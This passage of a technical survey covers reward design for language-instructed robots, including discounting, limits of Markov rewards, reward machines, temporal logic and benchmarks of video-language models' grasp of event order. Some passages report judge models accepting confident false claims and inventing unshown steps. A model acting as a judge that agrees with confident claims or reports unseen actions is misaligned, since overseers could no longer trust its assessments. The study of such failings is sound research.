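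With discounting, the order of frames affects the total, but only in that a given set of frames scores highest when the best ones come first. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first four frames have weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Suppose an open drawer scores 1 and a closed one 0. Two closed frames followed by two open ones total 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539, while two open frames followed by two closed ones total 1.9. With these scores, the film of the drawer closing gets the higher total for "open the drawer". This mistake may do little harm in training, because the robot can't choose whether the drawer starts open. It may do more harm when the robot can choose the order, as it usually can when there are two places to visit.

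### Two mats

Suppose the instruction is "go to the red mat, then the blue mat". The camera takes four frames, at times 0 to 3, and the robot starts on neither mat. A frame scores 0 if the robot is on neither mat, $a$ if it is on the red one and $b$ if it is on the blue one. The discount factor is 0.9.

| What the robot does | Frames | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | neither, red, neither, blue | $0.9a + 0.729b$ |
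| Blue, then red | neither, blue, neither, red | $0.9b + 0.729a$ |
| Goes to red and stays | neither, red, red, red | $2.439a$ |
| Nothing | neither, neither, neither, neither | 0 |

Only the robot in the top row follows the instruction, so it should earn more than each of the others. This gives three conditions:

- To beat blue-then-red, $0.171a$ must exceed $0.171b$, so $a > b$.
- To beat staying on red, $0.729b$ must exceed $1.539a$, so $b$ must be more than about $2.11a$.
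- To beat doing nothing, $0.9a + 0.729b$ must exceed 0.

The first two conditions together require $a > 2.11a$, so $a$ must be negative. Since $b$ is smaller than $a$, it is negative too. But then $0.9a + 0.729b$ is also negative, and the robot would do better to stay where it started. No choice of $a$ and $b$ meets all three conditions.

Giving "neither" a score other than 0 would not help, because adding the same constant to every score changes all four totals by the same amount. Changing the discount factor doesn't help either. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the first condition is still $a > b$, and the second becomes $b > (1 + 1/\gamma)\,a$, which leads to the same contradiction. At $\gamma = 1$, red-then-blue and blue-then-red tie.

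A designer might try using different scores at different times, such as paying for red only at time 1 and for blue only at time 3. This ranks the four trajectories in the table correctly, but it rewards a timetable, and a robot can follow the instruction at other times too. Consider two more successes and two more failures:

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | neither | red | blue | neither |
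| Success | neither | neither | red | blue |
| Failure | neither | red | red | neither |
| Failure | neither | neither | blue | blue |

At each time, the two successes together contain the same frames as the two failures. At time 2, for instance, each pair has one red frame and one blue frame. So even if each time has its own scores, the two successes have the same total score as the two failures, which means the successes can't both score higher than both failures.

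### Lingering, and other ways to combine scores

A sum also rewards the robot for staying in a high-scoring state, as with the lamp that scored higher by staying on than by flashing. This suits "stay on the red mat" but not "touch the wall once". Discounting doesn't change this. If contact scores 1 per frame and the discount factor is 0.99, a one-frame touch scores at most 1, but a hand resting on the wall for 100 frames scores about 63.

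Ending the episode at the first touch removes the reward for lingering, but it can reward the robot for delaying the touch, because CLIP similarities are usually above zero even for frames that don't show the goal. Suppose a frame with the hand near the wall scores 0.2 and one with the hand on it scores 0.3. A robot that touches the wall at once gets 0.3, while one that keeps its hand near the wall for 100 frames gets about 12.7. Baumli and colleagues' reward, which also ended the episode on success, avoided this by giving zero reward for frames below its threshold.

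Another option is to keep the frame scores but combine them differently. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the discounted sum as one of many ways to combine rewards into a single number. Others include the mean, the minimum and the maximum, and each can lead an agent to prefer different behaviour. The following table applies several of them to "touch the wall", scoring each frame 1 for contact and 0 otherwise, with no discounting.

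| Behaviour | Frame scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never touches | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Touches briefly | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Touches and holds | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Touches at the end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The sum and the mean of per-frame scores suit "keep touching the wall". They rank trajectories of equal length identically, but the mean doesn't favour longer ones. The last frame's score suits "be touching the wall when you finish". The maximum suits "at some point touch the wall", because one frame of contact is enough for the full score. The minimum suits prohibitions such as "don't spill anything". If a frame without a spill scores 1 and a frame with one scores 0, the minimum is 1 only if the robot never spilled in view of the camera.

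None of these solves the problem of the two mats. Without discounting, the mean, minimum and maximum all ignore order. The last frame is the same whether the robot went to red and then blue or straight to blue. Tang and colleagues also define a discounted maximum, which takes the largest of $r_1, \gamma r_2, \gamma^2 r_3$ and so on, but this fails too. For red-then-blue to beat staying on red, the maximum would have to be the $0.729b$ from the blue frame at time 3. In that case, a robot that goes to blue first gets at least $0.9b$.

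Standard training methods rely on the fact that the total from now on equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the total after that. Tang and colleagues show that many other combinations can be computed one reward at a time. For the maximum, the agent takes the larger of the next reward and $\gamma$ times the maximum of the rest. For the mean, it tracks two numbers, such as the count and the average so far. In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) trained agents on the maximum in two simulated goal-reaching environments and report benefits over ordinary training.

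A maximum can also be written as a sum if the agent remembers its best score so far. The reward at each step is then the amount by which the new frame's score exceeds that best score, or zero if it doesn't. Frame scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 produce rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the maximum, 0.6. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses extra information in the state to handle a wider range of objectives that are not sums.

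### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The mats are one example of a more general limit. A *Markov reward* can depend only on the environment's current state, the agent's action and the state that follows. It can still express more than a frame score, because it can use velocities and hidden facts such as whether a door is locked, and it can reward the step at which a drawer goes from closed to open. So if a Markov reward can't express a goal, a score based on single frames of the same environment can't either.

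Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. They defined a task in three ways. The designer may specify a set of acceptable *policies*, where a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. The designer may instead rank policies from better to worse, or rank trajectories of a given length. Both rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. A reward expresses a task if the totals it produces agree with what the designer specified. For a set of acceptable policies, this means that all of them earn the same expected total from the starting state and every other policy earns less. (A looser version lets the acceptable policies earn different amounts.)

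Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses. Their simplest counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. Imagine that the kitchen robot has to knock on two doors, one with its left hand and the other with its right. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for using the left or right hand at the first door, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ those at the second. The two correct trajectories together earn

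$$(x_L + \gamma y_R) + (x_R + \gamma y_L),$$

and the two incorrect ones, which use the same hand twice, earn

$$(x_L + \gamma y_L) + (x_R + \gamma y_R).$$

These sums are equal, so the correct trajectories can't both earn more than the incorrect ones. This is the same argument as for the mats with separate scores for each time.

In another of their examples, an agent on a grid can choose any direction but must always move in that direction. If random slips can carry the agent to any square, a reward that makes "always left" optimal has to make moving left optimal on every square. The same holds for up, right and down, so every action is optimal everywhere and wandering earns as much reward as walking straight. Without slips, the example is less convincing, because a reward could make the four straight paths from the starting square optimal. It would fail only to penalise policies that change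 direction on squares the agent never reaches.

Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment the designer knows completely, either finds a reward that expresses the task or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and the inexpressible share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This matters for rewards based on language because people expect the same sentence to work in more than one environment.

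*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a geometric test for when a single reward is enough. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. A single reward with a pass mark can separate good policies from bad ones exactly when no weighted average of the good points equals a weighted average of the bad ones. For the two doors, an equal average of the correct policies uses each hand at each door half of the time, and so does an equal average of the incorrect ones, so no single reward can separate them.

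Several rewards, each with its own pass mark, can express more than a single reward can. For the two doors, one reward can check for at least one left-hand knock and another for at most one, so that only the correct trajectories pass both. Miura solves the original two-state example in a similar way. Without discounting, even several rewards can't capture the order of frames, because reordering the frames leaves every total unchanged.

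### Fairness, risk and the ability to return

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three kinds of task that people might want in practice. It defines a task as a complete ranking of policies.

*Multi-objective* tasks combine several rewards. For example, the goal may be to make the worst-served objective do as well as possible. Suppose a robot has one treat and two dogs, and each dog's reward is 1 if it gets the treat. Always choosing the same dog leaves the other with an expected reward of 0, while tossing a coin gives each dog an expected 0.5, so the coin toss is better by this standard. But under any single reward, the expected total for the coin toss is the average of the totals for the two outcomes, so no single reward can rank it above both fixed choices. Skalse and Abate prove that one Markov reward can replace several only if the combined objective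 ranks policies by a weighted sum of those rewards.

The same theorem rules out strict priorities, such as "avoid spills first, and only then save time", except in trivial cases. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which preferences require a reward made of two numbers, where the agent uses the second only to break ties in the first.

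*Risk-sensitive* tasks call for reliable results, even at a lower average. For example, someone may prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half of the time and otherwise nothing, which averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by transforming the totals, for example by taking square roots, which turns the sure 5 into about 2.24 and gives the gamble an average of about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can produce such transformed totals for all conceivable trajectories. The only available transformations that keep the ranking of trajectories are multiplying every total by the same positive number and adding a constant.

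*Modal* tasks depend on what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot can obey this without ever going back. An ordinary reward can express the task in any one known environment, but someone has to work out which states allow a return. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal task in every environment. Even a complete video might not be enough to judge such a task. If the robot walks through a door that locks behind it and never tries the handle, the recording may not show that it can no longer return.

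How serious these limits are depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy with one fixed action per state is optimal under some Markov reward. In a real room, the robot's position between the mats differs from its starting position, so a designer who knew the best route could reward every step along it. But that designer would already have solved the task, and the reward would not transfer to a room with the mats elsewhere. Skalse and Abate prefer to require that the reward rank all policies correctly, because training on hard problems rarely finds the best policy, and the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

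### One bit of memory

These theorems assume a fixed definition of the state, but a designer may be free to change it. If the state includes a record of the past, a Markov reward can depend on that record. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their impossibility results come from excluding history.

For the mats, one bit of memory is enough. The bit $m$ starts at 0 and switches to 1 for good once a frame shows the robot on the red mat:

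$$m_0 = 0, \qquad m_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_t = 1 \text{ or } o_t \text{ shows red,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward is 1 when the robot is on the blue mat and $m_t = 1$, after which the episode ends. All other steps earn 0. In the original example, red-then-blue earns 0.729, while blue-then-red, staying on red and doing nothing all earn 0. The bit also works for the trajectories that separate scores for each time could not handle, where the two successes earn 0.81 and 0.729 and both failures earn 0. The total is still a discounted sum, but each term now depends on the bit as well as the frame.

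The robot also needs access to the bit. Otherwise, when it stands between the mats, it may be unable to determine whether to head for red or blue.

A designer who stored the entire past could express any score for a whole trajectory by giving that score at the end. That would also cover the cautious preference for a sure 5, because the final score could be the square root of the total so far. But it would make learning very hard. Even if every frame showed only "neither", "red" or "blue", there would be about $10^{143}$ possible histories of 300 frames, and the robot would almost never see the same one twice. Abel and colleagues give this growth in the number of histories as one reason for studying rewards without history.

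Memory doesn't remove every limit. The robot with one treat has no past to remember, and the coin toss still can't earn more reward than both of its outcomes. The ability to return depends on what is possible from the current state, which a record of past frames may not show. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for agents that may use their whole history, a Markov reward can represent a preference between policies exactly when the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about time. The fairness rule for the dogs breaks one of the standard axioms because it ranks the coin toss above both of its outcomes.

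The objection is right, though, for instructions like "red, then blue". Expressing the order takes very little memory, so the practical problem is deciding what to remember.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

A *reward machine* is a systematic way to supply such memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a machine with a finite set of internal states, each representing a stage of the task. At every step, the machine receives a list of the relevant facts that are true, such as "on the red mat", moves to its next internal state, and issues a reward. For the mats, the internal states could be "red not yet visited", "red visited" and "finished".

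The running example is an office robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in a state where reaching the office earns nothing. When the robot gets coffee, the machine moves to a second state, where reaching the office earns 1 and ends the task. In either state, stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The reward for entering the office therefore depends on the past, but it becomes an ordinary Markov reward once the robot's state includes the machine's state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make standard learning methods usable again.

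Knowing the stages can also speed up learning. If the robot wanders into the office without coffee, it gets no reward, but the machine can compute the reward the same step would have received with coffee. The robot can then learn how to reach the office before it has ever found the coffee.

A reward machine can track only as much as its finite set of internal states allows. "Knock three times" needs one state for each possible count of knocks so far. Timing "stir for two minutes" at ten frames a second could take about 1,200 states, which is clumsy but possible. But no reward machine can check that the robot knocked as often on the second door as on the first if the number of knocks has no upper limit.

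*Linear temporal logic*, which dates from a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, lets a designer write the instruction as a formula. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". $\mathsf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ is true now or at some later time, $\mathsf{G}\,p$ that it is true from now on, and $p\,\mathsf{U}\,q$ that $p$ stays true until $q$ becomes true, which must eventually happen. "At some point touch the wall" becomes $\mathsf{F}\,\text{wall}$, and "never spill" becomes $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{spill}$. The instruction for the mats becomes

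$$\mathsf{F}(\text{red} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{blue}).$$

Writing the formula can expose an ambiguity. This formula and the one-bit memory both accept a robot that visits blue, then red, then blue again. If the robot must not step on blue before red, the designer can add $\neg\text{blue}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{red}$.

A program can translate such a formula into an *automaton*, a machine that tracks which parts have been satisfied. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) does this for a formula that requires visiting three places in order while avoiding a fourth, then combines the automaton's state with the agent's. The logic describes only what happens, so, as Skalse and Abate note, it can't require that the robot be *able* to return. Other temporal logics can, because they also describe alternative futures.

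### Something has to set the bit

The one-bit memory works only if something detects when the robot reaches the red mat. In a reward machine, the *labelling function* does this by taking the current situation and listing the events that are true in it. Research on temporal logic usually assumes this function is given. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) and *SpecRLBench* (2026) both do so, and *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) updates its automaton at each step from the facts the function supplies. In a simulator, the function can be a few lines of code that read the robot's coordinates, but a robot with only a camera needs a model that recognises the events in images.

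As with false contact with the wall, one misleading frame is enough to cause an error, and here the error lasts for the rest of the episode. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a false detection of the red mat, the bit has a 63% chance of wrongly switching to 1 within 100 frames. The robot can then go straight to blue and collect the reward.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) tested this division of labour. A vision-language model checked images for individual events, and a reward machine tracked the stages. The paper compared this method with two rewards that gave the same model the full instruction. For one, the model estimated how much progress each frame showed, with the frames in shuffled order. For the other, it judged whether the task was complete. The table shows the share of successful attempts after training.

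| Task | Reward machine | Progress on full instruction | Completion of full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, then a green, then a blue triangle on a grid | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Pick up a red, then a green, then a blue box in a 3D room | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Close a drawer and a window, then lock both | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Agents trained with the machine did better on all 12 tasks. On the grid and in the 3D room, the agents trained without it could still remember earlier observations, so forgetting what they had done doesn't fully explain their lower scores there. Experts wrote the machines used for training, but this probably made little difference, because when a language model wrote them from the instructions, 114 of 120 matched the experts' versions.

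Recognising the events was harder in some scenes than writing the machine. For closing and locking the drawer and window, success rose from 0.53 to 0.97 when the simulator's true labels replaced the model's. This was the only task that depended on recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, which the model did least reliably. The method that scored 0.53 kept a probability for each stage instead of committing to one, using estimates of how often the model made mistakes and rules such as "a locked drawer can't open". When every label was treated as correct, success was 0.16.

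Parac and colleagues also tried showing the robot's history in the image. For "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", they asked a model to estimate progress from shuffled frames and measured how well its estimates correlated with the true order, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.54 with ordinary images and 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow. A yellow triangle shows in a single frame that the robot has already been there. When the model's labels were instead used to split the recording when the robot reached the triangle, and the model judged each part separately, the correlation was 0.99.

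A single image can show most of the events in these experiments, such as being at a triangle or having a drawer closed. A reward machine can build some activities out of such events. If the labelling function outputs whether the spoon is at the front, right, back or left of the pot, the machine can require these positions in order. It would then recognise a full circle, provided the camera takes frames often enough, and give no reward for a spoon held still.

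This works less well when the designer can't list the positions in advance, as with "wave goodbye" or "knock politely". The labelling function then has to recognise the event from a window of frames. If it scores those frames separately and adds up the scores, it discards their order before passing a label to the machine.

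## Do video-language models perceive the order of events?

A model can receive frames in the right order and still ignore the order. A high score on questions about videos doesn't rule this out, because one well-chosen frame is often enough to answer them. Researchers therefore test models on videos that contain the same events in different orders, and on reversed, shuffled or cut videos.

### Eight steps and an average

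*ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind, built to find out whether models could supervise tasks that can't be judged from the final state alone. It contains over 4,000 videos, most from a simulated home and the rest from real rooms and the game Minecraft. The simplest videos show one action, such as opening a door, and the longest show eight in a row. For each video, a model scored several written descriptions, and the highest-scoring one counted as its answer.

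The longer videos were grouped into two kinds of set. A *general* set had nine videos, some of which shared their first few steps and then differed. A *permutation* set had two or three videos of the same steps in different orders. For example, in one video someone puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks up the fork. In another in the same set, someone picks up the fork, puts it back in the sink and turns on the water.

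The study tested three models. For CLIP, it averaged the vectors of 32 frames, so their order could not affect the result. ViCLIP encoded eight frames as a video. OpenAI's GPT-4o received 16 frames, described them, wrote a summary and rated how well the summary matched each description.

CLIP, ViCLIP and GPT-4o all recognised objects well. On the permutation sets, CLIP and ViCLIP barely beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4o did better, but its score began to fall after four steps and had roughly halved by eight. But on the general sets, CLIP did about as well with eight steps as with two.

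CLIP could do this because the general sets seldom required information about the order of events. For example, the model might have to choose between "open the drawer, then pick up the banana" and "open the drawer, then pick up the spoon". An average over the frames still contains traces of the banana or the spoon, which is enough to choose. Wybitul and colleagues found that the number of frames and the size of the model mattered most on these sets, as one would expect if success depends on detecting the right objects.

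Even the permutation sets can contain small clues that don't depend on frame order. In the first fork video, a hand lifts the fork while the water is running, and in the second it never does, so someone could tell the videos apart from their unordered frames. *Before It Fades* (2026) describes a similar case, a question about how a hiding game ends. The question depends on order in principle, but the last frame shows the answer, so reversing the frames barely changed the model's response.

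*TimeBlind* (2026) prevents such shortcuts by using pairs of videos that share their objects and background and differ only in how things unfold over time. A model answers two questions about each video and gets credit only if all four answers are right, so guessing succeeds one time in 16. Luan, Zhang and colleagues report in *ORDO* (2026) that the open model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 25.0% of the pairs and Qwen3-VL-8B on 20.2%. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of all the models they tested to between 4% and 11%. This suggests that the models use the order of frames, but not well enough to pass most of the test.

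### The candle that grows back

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on videos that contradict what usually happens. One video shows a burning candle in reverse. The candle visibly grows back, but a model described it as melting.

The researchers also altered ordinary videos of people at home. They added *spatial* anomalies, such as an inserted object or a colour shift, which are visible in a single frame. They also shuffled frames, mixed scenes or cut out several seconds to create *temporal* anomalies, which can be detected only by comparing frames. The table shows how often people and some of the models noticed each kind.

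| | Spatial anomalies | Temporal anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3% | 2.9% |

The larger Qwen2.5-VL model was much better than the smaller one at spotting spatial anomalies, but no better at spotting temporal ones. Scores were low even though the grader, a language model, counted partly correct answers as correct.

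In another test, the researchers removed a meaningful action from a video and presented the rest as complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right list of remaining actions 70% of the time, compared with 82% for people. When it had to write a summary, it kept to what the video showed only 38% of the time, compared with 78% for people. If a model like this supplied the kitchen robot's reward, it could fill in the expected step and report that the robot washed a plate it had only dried.

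Familiar routines had a similar effect in a test that used cooking videos with rearranged segments. People and models had to identify which action came first or last, or put the actions in order. People were right 94.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1%, and the five other models between 13.6% and 24.5%. Across this test and two related ones, which used blank and unrelated videos, 56% to 70% of each model's mistakes matched the usual order of the recipe, compared with 2.6% of people's mistakes.

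A confident claim could also mislead the models. When a self-described expert gave a false order of events, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the claim 81.4% of the time and people rejected it 96.2% of the time, while every other model accepted it more than half the time. The test included no matching true claims, so some models may simply tend to agree with everything. Deferring to confident claims or agreeing with everything would be a problem for a judge that also reads the robot's own report.

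Sethuraman and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier, and several of the test sets are small. But other studies of open models found similar results. *ArrowGEV* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find when an event, such as opening a door, happens in a video. When the video was reversed, the door closed instead, but the model still tended to mark the stretch in which the door moved. Unlike a sum of frame scores, the model had access to the order of the frames, but it often failed to use that order.

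Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, measured how strongly models expect events to run forward. Seven open models answered questions about 95 clips played both forward and in reverse, and their accuracy was 19 to 33 points lower on the reversed versions. In six of the models, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers on reversed clips would have been right for the originals, compared with about 37% if the mistakes had been random. For example, when a time-lapse of construction was played backwards, so that it showed a demolition, models still described it as construction.

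Expecting events to run forward is usually sensible, since candles melt and don't grow back. This expectation is less helpful for judging a robot, because many household actions are just as possible in reverse. A robot can open or shut a drawer, and stack or unstack plates. During training it will also try sequences that people rarely film.

### Lost before the answer, or never there

A model may answer wrongly because it never registered the order of the frames, or because it registered the order but an expectation overrode it. Sethuraman and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart in Qwen2.5-VL-7B using *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from the numbers inside a network. If a probe can tell forward clips from reversed ones at some stage of the network, information about direction is accessible at that stage.

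Guessing would be right 50% of the time. At the vision encoder, which turns the frames into vectors, the probe was right 73.1% of the time. In the ninth layer of the language model it still managed 67.9%, but by the 18th layer it was down to 51.4%. The direction of time therefore reached the language model and faded before the layers that produce the answer. (The probes at the encoder and in the language model used different inputs, so the fall within the language model is the firmer evidence.)

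Camera movement gave a different result. The probes had to distinguish zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They reached 39.3% at the encoder and between 32% and 37% in the language model. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the model never encoded camera movement. That is a little too strong, because the scores are above chance and a more complex classifier might find more, but the signal was already weak at the encoder.

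The researchers found a structural reason why Qwen2.5-VL-7B has trouble combining frames. Its vision encoder merges neighbouring frames in pairs but does not compare moments after that, so the language model has to do all the comparing. To measure the effect, the researchers cut pictures into quarters and showed them to models and people either one after another, as a four-frame video, or together in a grid. Each question required information from more than one quarter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 4% of the time with the video and 48% with the grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% with the video and 76% with the grid, and people scored 84% and 96%. Both formats contained the same information, so spreading it over time caused the difference. Nobody outside Google can check whether Gemini has the same structural limit.

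If the order of events reaches the language model and is lost there, training that model further could fix the problem, but no later stage can recover the order if the encoder drops it.

### Pictures and page numbers

Video-language models also receive a position label with each frame, a numerical code for its place in the sequence. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the order in which the images arrive, Rahman fed clips in backwards but kept each frame's original label. A model should report the reversed event if it follows the order of the images and the original event if it follows the labels.

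The table shows the results for questions about which way something moves. Each question has four options, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Model | Reversed frames and labels: reports the reversed motion | Reversed frames, original labels: reports the reversed motion | Reversed frames, original labels: reports the original motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63% | 61% | 6% |
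| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2-8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

Qwen3-VL followed the images, while Molmo2 relied on the labels. Molmo2 can understand a reversed clip, as it did when the labels were reversed too, but changing the labels alone reversed its answer.

The difference is probably due partly to how the models are built. In Molmo2, every frame can draw on every other frame, so the model has little information about their order besides the labels and any written timestamps. Qwen3-VL lets each frame draw only on those that entered before it, which gives the model another source of information about order. Rahman considers this explanation unsettled because the models also differ in their training. All of them have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

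The frame labels are correct in everyday use, so relying on them is fine. But if a robot's software numbered the frames wrongly, the two kinds of model would fail differently. Ordinary test scores would not reveal this difference, because both kinds gained about 20 points from seeing the full video instead of a single frame.

Rahman also measured how much a well-known set of questions about time depends on frame order. When the frames were shuffled, the two families' scores fell by 30 to 33 points on questions about the order of events, 37 points on questions about a changing attribute, such as a colour, and about one point on questions about which action is taking place. A single average over all these questions doesn't show whether a model can put events in order.

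### What training on right answers teaches

Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, tested whether models learn to use order when they are rewarded for answering questions about time correctly. They trained four open models with reinforcement learning on questions that a program can mark. Some questions were about simulated objects that collide. Other tasks used real videos and asked the model to put shuffled pieces back in order, tell whether a clip ran forwards, or pick the frame that came next.

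They then tested the models on 105 new collision questions, with the frames in order, with the frames shuffled, and with no frames. The table gives the results for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| Model | Training | In order | Shuffled | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 37.1% | 40.0% | 17.1% |
| 8B | collision questions | 41.9% | 42.9% | 27.6% |
| 4B | none | 16.2% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
| 4B | collision questions | 35.2% | 22.9% | 24.8% |
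| 4B | real-video tasks | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% |

The 8B model improved more without frames than with them, so part of what it learned was how to answer such questions in general, perhaps by guessing better or using the right format. After training on collisions, the 4B model did benefit from frame order, scoring 12.4 points higher with ordered frames than with shuffled ones. Training on the real-video tasks, including restoring a shuffled order, raised its score further but left almost no difference between ordered and shuffled frames.

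Sadhu and Cooper made 41 such comparisons across models, kinds of training and tests. In 38 of them, the uncertainty interval for the advantage of ordered frames included zero. The intervals were typically about ten points wide, so order may still have made a difference. Shuffled frames also keep many clues to their original order. For example, a frame of two balls rolling apart after a crash clearly belongs after one of them approaching, wherever it sits in the sequence.

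Training on collisions alone also lowered the 8B model's score on questions about time in real videos, from 70.7% to 44.0%. Adding real videos to the training prevented most of this loss.

The weak effect on order is what the reward would lead one to expect. It pays for a right answer however the model reaches it, and if a loose pile of frames contains the answer, the model has no reason to learn their order. Luan and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing training data. Let $M$ be the frames of a clip without their order, let $q$ be the question, and let $c$ and $c'$ be two possible answers. The data make order necessary if

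$$P(M \mid q, c) = P(M \mid q, c').$$

A test of whether a model perceives order should make each set of frames equally likely under either answer. The simplest way to do this is to pair each clip with its reversal. If a ball rolls left in half of the clips, and the other half are the same clips played backwards, every set of frames occurs once with the answer "left" and once with "right". A model that ignores order then can't do better than 50%.

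Luan and colleagues trained three open models on 4,000 artificial clips that followed this rule exactly or nearly. Average accuracy on four tests of motion and order rose by 4.9 to 7.6 points. The same training with shuffled frames changed average accuracy by less than one point. On *TimeBlind*'s pairs, which were not used in the design, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 25.0% to 42.7%.

The trained model also relied more on frame order when answering. On TOMATO, a set of questions designed to be hard to answer from single frames, training raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 32.1% to 54.6% with frames in their original order, but only from 23.3% to 25.6% with shuffled frames. Many of the largest gains were on questions about direction, speed and repetition, so the training may help less with the order of separate events.

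The vision encoders stayed fixed during this training, so they must already have been passing on enough information about the kinds of motion on which performance improved. The language models learned to make better use of that information.

### Which came first, or is it unclear?

Most of these tests assume that the frames contain the answer. A judge of robot behaviour can't assume this, because the camera may have missed the decisive moment. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests both whether a model can order two actions when the frames show which came first and whether it declines to answer when they don't.

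The benchmark has 579 *event families*. Each family has one real recording of somebody handling objects, one question about which of two actions came first, and four selections of frames. In one family, somebody turns on a lamp and opens a notebook.

| Selection | Frames | What they usually show |
|---|---|---|
| H | four, spread over the recording | which action came first |
| L | four, bunched near the start and the end | the situation before and after both actions |
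| K | the frames of L plus two from the middle | which action came first |
| P | the frames of L plus two more from near the ends | the situation before and after, in more detail |

In the lamp family, L begins with the lamp off and the notebook closed and ends with the lamp on and the notebook open. Both actions must have happened, but either could have come first, so the right answer is "unclear". H and L have the same number of frames, as do K and P, so the number of frames can't explain a difference in a model's answers within either pair.

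Frames establish an action only if they show it taking place or show a change that only this action could have produced. For example, frames that show a lamp off and later lit establish that somebody switched it on. An end state alone is never enough. If the lamp is lit from the first frame, somebody may have switched it on before the recording began.

To establish the order, the frames must also show one action finished before the other begins. The final arrangement of objects doesn't count as evidence. If shoes end up on top of a folded garment, the right answer is still "unclear", even though most people would guess that somebody folded the garment first. By this standard, a clean, dry plate would not establish that the robot washed it before drying it. This strictness suits training because an agent may reach a familiar result in an unlikely way.

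Claude, which was not one of the tested models, drafted the questions and labels, and at least two people checked every item. Two people independently labelled 128 selections and agreed completely on 125.

The sparse frames of L showed evidence of some kinds of action much more often than others. Feng and colleagues sorted the actions into four kinds: moving something; opening, closing or switching something; transforming something; and merely handling something, as in lifting or touching it. In L, 87% of the handling actions lacked evidence, compared with 14% to 25% of the other kinds. Handling, like a knock, often leaves no visible change, whereas an opened drawer stays open. The exact figures depend on the researchers' leaving out the middle of the recording, so they don't show how often ordinary sampling would miss a touch.

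The researchers asked the models each question twice, once with the two actions in each order, which makes eight questions per family. They told the models to choose "unclear" unless the images established the order of both actions. The table shows how often the three closed models and some of the open ones were right.

| Model | Frames show the order | Frames don't show the order | All eight answers in a family right |
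|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 97.7% | 96.9% | 90.5% |
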